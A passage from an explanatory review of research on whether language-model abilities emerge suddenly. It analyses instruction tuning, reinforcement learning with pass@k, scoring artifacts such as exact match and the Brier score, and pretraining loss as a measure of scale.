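Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) made this comparison in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They tuned 90 models, starting from LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. For the main experiments, they used 37 of FLAN's datasets and trained each model on 20,000 examples. Because of the cost, they repeated the tuning with three seeds only for LLaMA-2 13B.

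They compared five settings:

- the base model without examples;
- the base model with real examples from the task's training data;
- a model tuned by FLAN's method, without examples;
- SampleGen, a model tuned to write two examples of the task before it answers;
- the base model with the examples that SampleGen wrote.

SampleGen is meant to separate understanding an instruction from carrying it out, since a model has to understand an instruction to write suitable examples for it. SampleGen might answer without using the examples it wrote, so the team also gave those examples to the base model.

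The 21 tests included three that earlier work had classed as emergent (SocialIQA, Logical Deduction and Strange Stories) and three that it had not (Tracking Shuffled Objects, GSM8K and Causal Judgment). These are some of the scores for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, averaged over three seeds:

| Test | In the tuning data? | Chance | Base | Base, real examples | Tuned | SampleGen | Base, SampleGen's examples |
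|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Yes | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 | 87.3 | 35.9 |
| BoolQ | Yes | 50 | 41.8 | 65.1 | 82.3 | 76.5 | 65.1 |
| QNLI | Similar tasks | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 | 60.7 | 48.4 |
| StoryCloze | Similar tasks | 50 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 | 79.2 | 63.2 |
| SocialIQA | No | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 | 62.2 | 54.1 |
| Logical Deduction | No | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 | 22.2 | 21.2 |
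| Strange Stories | No | 50 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 50.2 | 45.5 | 39.8 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | No | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K, four options | No | 25 | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 52.0 |
| Causal Judgment | No | 50 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 46.5 |

On all six tests in the lower part of the table, which belonged to none of the task types in the tuning data, the base model with real examples scored higher than the tuned model. We would expect this if tuning only gave access to an existing ability. But the evidence comes only from SocialIQA, GSM8K and, more weakly, Logical Deduction, because neither model scored clearly above chance on the other three tests, so there was no ability to explain. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 showed the same pattern on SocialIQA, where the base model with examples scored 51.6 percent and the tuned model scored 48.0.

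SampleGen's examples raised the base model's score on SocialIQA from 37 to 54 percent. SampleGen had apparently identified the type of question from the instruction, and two examples were enough to convey much of that to the base model. The rise on GSM8K, from 0.7 to 52 percent, is harder to interpret. A score of 0.7 percent is far below chance, so the base model was not choosing among the options at all, and almost any examples in the right format might have helped.

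SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, is the opposite case. SampleGen answered 87 percent of its questions correctly, but the base model stayed near chance even with SampleGen's examples. SNLI was in the tuning data, so SampleGen could have learned the task there.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also reworded the SocialIQA prompt in six increasingly convoluted ways. The first rewording lowered the score of the base model with examples by 11 points but did not lower the tuned model's. By the sixth, the base model had fallen to 48.0 percent and the tuned model to 52.8 percent. When the team translated the prompt into Scottish Gaelic, every model's score fell to about chance. They took the shared decline as further evidence that tuned and base models have similar limits. The different rates of decline suggest that the tuned model was better at interpreting unusual requests.

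### A correlation with two possible causes

The main finding was a statistically significant rank correlation between the scores of tuned models and those of their base models when given examples. A rank correlation is 1 if the tasks have the same order of difficulty for both models, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. In a side experiment on NLI, the correlation was 0.78 between the tuned model and SampleGen, and 0.71 between the tuned model and the base model with SampleGen's examples. The correlation between SampleGen and the base model with those examples was 0.36, which was not significant.

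Bigoulaeva and colleagues concluded that a tuned model, like its base model, can solve only tasks that pretraining prepared it for, though the tuning data also has some influence. As further support, they noted that tuned models have trouble with altered tasks, such as addition in base 9.

Some tasks are harder than others for almost any model, so even two unrelated models would produce correlated scores. In the published results for all 21 tests, the scores of the tuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 have a rank correlation of 0.68 with those of its own base model given real examples. The correlation is 0.65 with the scores of the Mistral base model given real examples, though Mistral had no part in training the tuned LLaMA-2. On the 15 multiple-choice tests, with the chance score subtracted from each, both correlations are about 0.7.

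So we can learn very little from the correlation about what a tuned model inherits from its own base model. A better test would use many base models to see whether one that is unusually good at a task for its general level is still unusually good at it after tuning. Researchers could also compare answers to individual questions. If tuning gives access to an existing ability, a tuned model and its base model should succeed on the same questions more often than two unrelated models of similar accuracy do.

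### A possible counterexample

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that tuned models cannot solve any task that base models cannot solve with examples. One clear exception would refute it, and their results on QNLI look like one. QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question. In another experiment, they tuned the 13-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of tasks:

| Tuning data | QNLI (chance 50) | MNLI (chance 33) |
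|---|---|---|
| None; base model with examples | 51.5 | 41.5 |
| Text-writing tasks only | 54.3 | 37.6 |
| All types of task except NLI | 66.3 | 51.2 |
| The same, plus MNLI | 68.0 | 64.8 |
| The same, plus QNLI | 74.4 | 56.5 |

The model tuned without any NLI data beat the base model given examples by 15 points on QNLI. It scored between 60 and 69 percent with every seed, and the 7-billion-parameter version also scored higher, at 59.4 percent against 52.3. Judging from the scores, the test had about 2,500 questions, so sampling error is about 1 point.

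This could be a new ability. The tuning data still included reading comprehension and paraphrase, and practice at finding answers in a passage might well help a model judge whether a sentence answers a question. The base model may also have had the ability already, with the examples failing to bring it out. The team limited SampleGen to two examples to save time and did not test whether a much longer prompt would have lifted the base model above chance.

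The tasks in the text-writing row also came with instructions. If learning to follow instructions were enough to unlock the ability QNLI tests, the model tuned on those tasks should have scored much higher than 54 percent. But it had not practiced choosing from a list of answers, so it might have understood the question and answered in the wrong form. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that scores rose as the tuning data became more similar to the test tasks, but with so few test tasks the trend was not statistically significant.

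They also conclude that fears of an existential threat from abilities beyond the training data are overstated. That conclusion is far too broad to draw from three models with at most 13 billion parameters and a correlation that shared difficulty could produce.

*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) took a stronger position, that instruction tuning does not improve a model's knowledge or skills at all. With LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, the models learned only how to begin a response and what style to use. Full tuning made their knowledge worse. The large gain on SNLI is hard to reconcile with that position as a general rule, because real examples had barely helped the base model there.

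### Tuning without the instructions

Removing the instructions from the tuning data also tests the two explanations. The model is still trained on the same tasks, so it should gain any skills that come from practice, but it has no chance to learn how requests work.

Wei and colleagues tuned one version of FLAN on inputs and outputs alone, and another on inputs labeled only with the task and dataset. Both did much worse than FLAN on held-out tasks, so what the model learned about instructions made a large difference, and practice at other tasks does not explain most of FLAN's zero-shot gain. We would expect this result if instruction tuning gives access to abilities the model already has.

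One weakness of the control is that either version might have learned useful skills that the test could not bring out. The version without labels never saw an instruction during tuning, but the researchers tested it on ordinary instructions because otherwise it could not have known what to do. They tested the labeled version both with instructions and with labels, but the labels for held-out tasks were also new to it. Giving both versions worked examples of the held-out tasks would have been a good way to check for such skills.

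Another experiment in the same paper suggests that FLAN had gained more than an understanding of requests. In prompt tuning, researchers leave the model unchanged and train a short sequence of artificial input vectors to maximize its performance on a task. This is a stronger form of elicitation than giving the model a few examples, because it can use a whole training set. Wei and colleagues applied it to FLAN and its base model on types of tasks they had left out of the instruction tuning. FLAN performed better in every comparison, often by more than 10 percent with only 32 training examples.

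Training the prompt on the full dataset did not close the gap, so the base model probably lacked more than a description of the task. Still, instruction tuning may have made the model easier to steer without adding any skill specific to those tasks. FLAN also improved on every type of task when the prompt included examples, most of all on tasks with complex outputs such as translation. Even a tuned model's zero-shot score can therefore understate its ability.

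### Counting repeated attempts

Researchers have studied the same question for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This often improves accuracy greatly, but researchers disagree about whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not solve at all.

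The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 16 percent to 45 percent. With 256 attempts at each, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 99.4 percent chance of solving B, so its average is 99.7 percent. The trained model's average is only 50 percent because it can no longer solve B, even though it solves A more reliably.

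Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. The tests covered mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mostly with models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base models had no worked examples in their prompts, so these results may understate their ability.

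A model can also reach the right number by bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely over many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

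The result also holds for a much smaller model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed before training and solved afterwards, when it gave only its most probable answer. Sampling from the base model gave these results:

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 0.235 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

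The base model could already solve every problem that training had seemed to make solvable. The same paper also found a modest gain from longer training. After an apparent plateau, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent under a lenient scoring rule, which suggests that the gain did not come only from better formatting.

### Why training can stall, and evidence that it need not

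Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning has difficulty with the hardest problems. A common algorithm samples a group of attempts and gives each one a weight:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here r is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4, so training makes the correct attempt more likely. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from the reward on problems that would require a new ability.

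In experiments on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. Cai and colleagues then tried three rounds of a different procedure. In each round, they chose 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could solve, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and continued with reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. The teacher's solutions to a small number of problems seem to have been enough to help the models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

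There is also evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning adds abilities without a teacher. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable fraction became solvable during training, both on a held-out test and on problems like those in the training data. The overall score did not show this gain because even more problems became unsolvable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also found that training can remove solutions that the base model could reach, so an unchanged total may include gains offset by losses.

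But 256 failures don't prove that the base model can't solve a problem. If the model has a 0.2 percent chance of success per attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts about 60 percent of the time. The base model might solve some of these problems if researchers tested it again, which is why *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* includes a separate analysis of sampling noise.

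Selecting problems because one model solved them causes the opposite error. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) selected eight problems that a base model and its trained version had both failed in 16 attempts, but that a third system had each solved at least once. The third system's accuracy on these problems was 9.4 percent in the original sample and 3.6 percent with 256 samples. The paper does not treat the eight problems as evidence of a new ability.

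Ordinary reinforcement learning seems mostly to make existing abilities more reliable, and sometimes to add new ones. The same may not be true of instruction tuning, because it trains the model on answers from outside rather than on its own attempts. In this respect it is more like distillation, and Yue and colleagues found that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model however many attempts each was given. Developers now use larger models to write much of their tuning data, so their small models may be gaining abilities in this way.

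Pass@k can't show whether instruction tuning added an ability or gave access to one on the tests used with FLAN and T0, because most of those were multiple-choice. With four options, random guessing finds the right answer at least once in 16 attempts 99 percent of the time. Researchers need tests with written answers that are hard to guess, or another elicitation method such as prompt tuning.

### What this means for claims of emergence

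If tuning only gives access to an ability, that most weakens the claim that small models lack it. A small base model that does badly without examples may still have the ability, and a threshold like FLAN's would then mark the size at which models learn to follow instructions rather than the size at which they can do the tasks. It also weakens the claim that abilities are unpredictable, because a developer could estimate what a tuned model will do by testing its base model with examples. Researchers have also lightly fine-tuned small models to forecast what larger ones will do. The ability could still appear suddenly, however, if the base model's own performance jumps at some size.

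If instruction tuning adds the ability, small base models do lack it, but models of that size can still gain it through tuning. The claim that the ability appears suddenly as models get larger is again unaffected. The claim that it is unpredictable becomes more plausible, because even a thorough test of the base model would not reveal what tuning could add.

Whether instruction tuning adds an ability or gives access to one can differ from task to task. On SocialIQA, which an earlier study had classed as emergent, a 7-billion-parameter base model did well with examples in the prompt and no tuning, so the ability was already present at that size. On QNLI, the same model stayed close to chance with examples but rose above it after tuning on other types of task. Nobody has yet shown whether a better prompt would have raised it above chance without tuning.

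## Choosing the score and the measure of scale

Researchers who graph an emergent ability choose a score for the vertical axis and a measure of scale for the horizontal axis. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps come from the choice of score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replaced model size with pretraining loss on the horizontal axis and found thresholds that remained even with smoother scores.

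### How steady progress can look like a jump

Many tests use exact match, which gives a point for an entirely correct answer and nothing for any other. Suppose that an answer has L tokens, that the model gets each token right with probability p, and that errors are independent, so one wrong token does not make another more likely. The chance of a fully correct answer is then

$$\text{exact match} = p^L$$

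For answers of 10 tokens, this gives:

| p | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors in a typical answer but raises exact match by only 11 points. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 removes another 1.5 errors and raises exact match by 49 points. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores would think the model had learned almost nothing at first and then suddenly learned a lot.

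Schaeffer and colleagues connect p to model size through the loss. If ℓ(N) is the loss on each answer token for a model with N parameters, then

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}, \qquad \text{exact match} \approx e^{-L\,\ell(N)}$$

If ℓ falls smoothly as models grow, p rises smoothly too, but p raised to the power L stays nearly flat at first and then climbs steeply. The climb begins at a larger model size when the answer is longer.

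A short test makes the flat stretch look even flatter. At p = 0.5, a model answers about one question in 1,000 correctly, so it would get every question wrong on a 100-question test about 91 percent of the time. Researchers would need about 3,100 questions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one correct answer. Gaps between the model sizes tested also make the improvement look more like a jump.

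A multiple-choice answer is usually a single letter, so p^L cannot explain a jump there. Schaeffer and colleagues point instead to the all-or-nothing scoring of each question. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.35 gets no point, while a slightly larger model that gives them 0.34 and 0.33 gets the full point. However, the average over a whole test jumps only if many questions switch from wrong to right at about the same model size. Otherwise, it rises gradually.

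### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. By exact match, the abilities looked emergent when the answer had four or five digits. The team then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer. By this score, performance improved gradually with model size. With more test questions, every model also scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor for each extra digit, as p^L predicts.

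OpenAI's public interface offered only four of these models at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the second largest. GPT-3's published scores for three-digit addition begin to rise between those two sizes, at 13 billion parameters.

Those published scores allow a rough check of how much p^L explains. About half of the sums have three digits and half have four. If every digit is equally likely to be right, exact match equals (p³ + p⁴)/2, which we can solve for p:

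| Parameters | Exact match (%) | Implied p for each digit |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 350 million | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 760 million | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 13 billion | 8.4 | 0.48 |
| 175 billion | 80.4 | 0.94 |

The implied p rises by only 0.10 across the first six models, then doubles between 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Correcting for answer length makes the rise much less steep but leaves a clear bend. The digits of a sum are not independent, because a mistake in carrying affects the next column. GPT-3's tokens can also hold several digits, in which case the exponent should be smaller and the bend would be sharper. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false but find that the approximation reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

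For other model families, the team had to rely on published BIG-Bench results. They used an "emergence score", which compares a family's full range of scores, y, with the typical step from one model size to the next:

$$E = \pm\,\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\text{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

The sign is positive if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst score does. Of the 39 preferred scoring methods in BIG-Bench, at most five showed possible emergence. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities on Jason Wei's hand-labeled list.

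Berti and colleagues object that the team's cutoff, an emergence score above 100, is very strict. In their example, four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points. Dividing the total rise of 85 points by the median step of 10 gives an emergence score of 8.5, far below the cutoff despite the obvious jump. The 92 percent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks overall used exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. Some of the other 37 methods, such as one for bias against gender minorities, suit only a narrow kind of task.

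Schaeffer and colleagues also rightly warn that, with so many combinations of task, scoring method and model family, a few would look emergent by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and they count about 40 scoring methods and 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (they put it at roughly a million). They also rescored LaMDA's answers to several multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities of all the options, and the jumps disappeared.

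In their final experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team counted only the reconstructions whose error was below a fixed cutoff, an ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They produced similar jumps in networks that recognize handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. These results show that a score can create a jump. The evidence on whether scores created the published jumps in language models comes from GPT-3 and BIG-Bench, and the team claims only that some of the reported abilities seem to be mirages.

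### What an improving loss can hide

Wei and colleagues partly anticipated this argument in 2022, when they found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks fell across LaMDA models that still scored near chance, although the details of their analysis support both sides.

The model has to write its answer in three of the tasks, which are altered arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, and unscrambling words. The loss on these tasks fell even while nearly every answer was wrong, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But it also began to fall faster at about the model size where the usual score began to rise. The p^L explanation assumes a smooth loss, so it cannot account for this bend in the loss curve. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a later reply to critics, Wei singles out transliteration as a case where the bend is large and would have been hard to predict.

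On the other three tasks, which were multiple choice, larger models had a lower loss on both the correct and the wrong answers. This can happen without any progress on the task. Suppose a small model chooses one of two options at random and gives it a probability of 0.99. Its average loss on the correct option is about 2.31, the mean of −ln 0.99 and −ln 0.01, and its average loss on the wrong option is the same. If a larger model gives both options a probability of 0.5, both losses fall to 0.69, even though the larger model is still guessing. On the three tasks, accuracy rose substantially at the model size where the losses on correct and wrong answers diverged. A falling loss on the correct answer is therefore weak evidence of progress unless researchers also report the loss on wrong answers.

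Wei and colleagues also tried scores that give partial credit on three tasks with written answers, and the jumps remained. One of these scores was BLEU, which counts the word sequences an answer shares with a reference. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that BLEU can also change abruptly. It usually multiplies the results for sequences of one to four words, so a three-word answer can score zero even if it matches the reference perfectly. In their simulations, BLEU falls steeply after a small increase in errors. A jump that remains under BLEU could therefore still come from the scoring.

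### When partial credit measures the ability

Whether a smoother score is better depends on what a model must do to earn credit. Wei gives the example of 15 + 23. A user wants 38, and 37 is no use. Any rule for how much credit 37 deserves would be arbitrary.

Berti and colleagues make a similar objection to token edit distance. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If a model answers 2724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They conclude that the score rewards answers that look similar rather than correct arithmetic. Their objection is only partly fair, because addition is done column by column, and a model that gets three of four columns right may have learned most of the procedure. The numerical size of the error would be a worse guide, since the same mistake in a digit produces an error of 7 in the last column and 7,000 in the first.

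A more serious problem is that a model can earn partial credit without being able to add. To get the last digit of 4237 + 5487, it only needs to have learned that two numbers ending in 7 add up to a number ending in 4. It can often get the first digit by a rough estimate. The middle digits require carrying, which is the hard part of addition. A model could also improve its edit distance just by learning to reply with a four-digit number instead of a sentence. Its score would rise smoothly as it picked up these habits, even if it then learned to carry all at once.

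Reporting the accuracy of each digit separately would show this, especially if the test included sums that need several carries in a row. In general, partial credit measures the ability when the parts are real steps in the task and a model cannot get them right by an easier method. Some tasks have no such parts. For example, Wei and colleagues left word unscrambling out of their test of partial-credit scores because they thought exact match was the only sensible score for it.

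Partial credit can also help with forecasting, even if it does not measure the ability itself. Wei agrees that a smooth score would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict exact match in a larger model. In 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that any smooth score made this possible, and Schaeffer and others later studied the question.

### Evidence from smoother scores and more models

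Some changes remain sharp even when researchers measure them by loss. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies, the models memorized almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above that threshold, they learned the facts, and the transition was visible in the loss on the biographies. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model reduces its average loss most by using its parameters for ordinary web text, so a model learns the biographies only when it has parameters to spare.

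Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found that scores on all 12 tests changed gradually with model size, though they did not always rise. This is good evidence against a universal size at which an ability appears, but weaker evidence against jumps within one model family. Models trained on different data may have different thresholds, and averaging over them would produce a gradual curve.

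*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that choosing the score carefully can reduce irregular scaling but not eliminate it. Part of the remaining irregularity comes from differences between training runs that vary only in their seed.

### Using pretraining loss to measure scale

Parameter count doesn't reflect how much text a model was trained on. Wei and colleagues suggested instead using a model's perplexity on general text, which is a transformation of its loss. Du and colleagues later tested the idea much more thoroughly.

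They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion to 3 trillion tokens, saving a copy about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 models from scratch with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. All of them used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same architecture. The team tested these base models on 12 datasets, mostly with worked examples in the prompt:

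| How the score changed | English datasets | Chinese datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Rose from the beginning | TriviaQA (facts), HellaSwag (sentence completion), RACE (reading), WinoGrande (pronouns) | NLPCC-KBQA (facts), ClozeT (sentence completion), C3 (reading), CLUEWSC (pronouns) |
| Stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 | MMLU (exams in 57 subjects), GSM8K (math problems) | C-Eval (exams), GSM8K-Chinese (math problems) |

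Models of different sizes performed alike when their loss was the same. On each test, the points for all three large models fell on a single curve when score was plotted against loss. On the eight datasets where scores rose from the beginning, the linear correlation between loss and score was between −0.96 and −0.99. When the same scores were plotted against training compute, the points for different models did not form a single curve on most tasks.

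Du and colleagues found the same general pattern in two other families, LLaMA and Pythia. The main exception was the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which did worse during the first tenth of its training than smaller models with the same loss. They could not confirm the thresholds in these families, because no Pythia model beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K and LLaMA's developers had not published its intermediate checkpoints' scores on those tests.

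MMLU accuracy stayed at chance for models with a loss above 2.2 and climbed gradually as loss fell below that. This supports the claim that models with a high loss lack the ability, but the change is not much of a jump. A gradual climb is easier to extrapolate than a jump once a developer has trained models with a loss below 2.2.

These results also show that all-or-nothing scoring does not always produce a flat stretch. RACE and MMLU are both sets of multiple-choice exam questions, and the team scored them by accuracy with examples in the prompt. RACE scores rose from the beginning, while MMLU scores stayed flat. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU's greater difficulty explains the difference, since RACE supplies a passage that contains the information and MMLU requires knowledge of law, medicine and other subjects.

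Schaeffer and colleagues' model also depends on the loss on a given task falling as smoothly as the pretraining loss. Du and colleagues point out that the two can differ, because the pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text. The loss on math problems could stay flat and then drop without visibly affecting that average.

### The Brier score

To find out whether the thresholds came from the scoring, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval in two other ways. One was the average probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used on LaMDA. For n questions with C options each, it is

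$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(y_{ij}-\hat{y}_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here ŷ is the probability the model gives an option, and y is 1 if the option is correct and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives the correct option a probability of 1 scores zero. With four options, a model that gives each one 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

That 0.75 is the proper baseline for guessing, because a model can approach it from above without learning anything about the questions. The table shows three invented models on a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often:

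| What the model does | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives option A a probability of 1 every time | 25% | 1.50 |
| Gives every option 0.25 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Gives one option 0.9 and is right 40% of the time | 40% | 1.05 |

The Brier score halves from the top row to the middle one, although both models ignore the question. Du and colleagues saw this kind of early improvement on MMLU and C-Eval. The Brier score started falling while the loss was still above the threshold, but it fell below 0.75 only once the loss was below the threshold. Accuracy and the probability of the correct option also rose above the level of guessing at about that point.

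The bottom row shows the opposite problem. That model has some ability, since it gives the correct option an average probability of 0.38, well above the 0.25 expected from guessing. But its Brier score is worse than guessing because it is far too confident. The Brier score alone therefore cannot prove that an ability is absent. The case for a threshold on MMLU is fairly strong because all three scores agree.

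Du and colleagues also reinterpreted the LaMDA result. The four tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored have two, two, four and five options. Du and colleagues had to infer that the published Brier scores are averages over the options. If so, guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16 respectively, and only the largest LaMDA model did better. The smooth improvement among the smaller models may have been a reduction in overconfidence.

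The evidence for the other thresholds is weaker because Du and colleagues rescored only the two exam datasets. They scored GSM8K by exact match after the model had written out its reasoning, and a mistake in any step can make the final number wrong. The flat stretch on GSM8K could therefore come from the mechanism Schaeffer and colleagues described.

A smoother score also cannot reveal knowledge that a model is unable to express in the required format. Small models often have trouble linking a letter to the option it stands for, and if a model cannot do that, the probabilities it gives the letters will be uninformative too. The early improvement on RACE makes this a less likely explanation for the MMLU threshold. Comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the full text of each option would test it directly.

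### Small models trained on more text

Measuring scale by loss helps explain why small models now have abilities that once seemed to require large ones. If all models train on the same number of tokens, the loss depends on the number of parameters:

$$\ell(N) = \ell_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here ℓ∞ is the lowest loss that larger models can approach, and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability appears once the loss is below a threshold η, solving ℓ(N) < η gives the size needed:

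$$N > N_0\,(\eta - \ell_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

On a graph of score against model size, the ability will appear to emerge at the size where the loss crosses the threshold. That size holds only for a given amount of training text, because training on more text lowers the loss at every size and lets a smaller model cross the same threshold. Du and colleagues cite the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered data.

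Their own experiments fit this account. All the models of up to 6 billion parameters that were trained on at most 500 billion tokens stayed close to chance on the exams and math problems. The 1.5-billion and 6-billion-parameter models trained on 3 trillion tokens followed the same curve as the 32-billion-parameter one. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, began to beat chance in a four-option exam format only after training on several trillion tokens.

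Du and colleagues therefore propose defining an ability as emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition still requires the ability to be absent in some models, but it no longer depends on model size. A small model with the ability is not a counterexample if its loss is low enough.

### When losses are not comparable

A loss of 2.2 can be compared only across models with the same tokenizer and the same kind of text. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula would give a size of about 2.7 billion parameters for that loss, but the estimate wouldn't apply here because they used different text and tokens.

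The choice of tokenizer affects the loss because the loss is averaged per token. Suppose two models predict a 40-byte sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 20 nats. If one tokenizer splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 8, the models' losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5. Researchers can remove this difference by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes and converting it to bits, which gives 20 / (40 × ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per byte, for both models.

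*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) used bits per byte on a common validation text to compare models of several sizes trained with different ways of stretching limited data. Average accuracy on five tests followed a single curve when plotted against this measure. Small models get almost everything wrong on tests such as GSM8K, so for those tests the paper measured the bits per byte of the reference answer, which also followed a single curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a similar result across model families, with a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and scores for 31 models on 12 benchmarks.

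Even in a common unit, loss depends on the text used to measure it. A model trained on children's stories may predict new stories very well without having learned anything about law. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that changing the validation text could reverse which of two pretraining datasets looked better. *Small-Scale Experiments* therefore claims a match between loss and ability only for models with the same pretraining data.

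Berti and colleagues describe a clear case in which perplexity did not track accuracy. Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on other languages, including Basque. They trained one version only on the new language and another on a mix with 20 percent English. The two ended with almost the same perplexity on the new language, but their accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. In Basque, the accuracy of the version with English jumped by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other version made no similar jump. Within the first 2,000 steps, the version without English had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, but this did not show in its loss on Basque text.

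*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that were trained on the same data and differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training. Some had nearly the same pretraining loss but performed differently on later tasks, and in some cases the model with the lower loss did worse.

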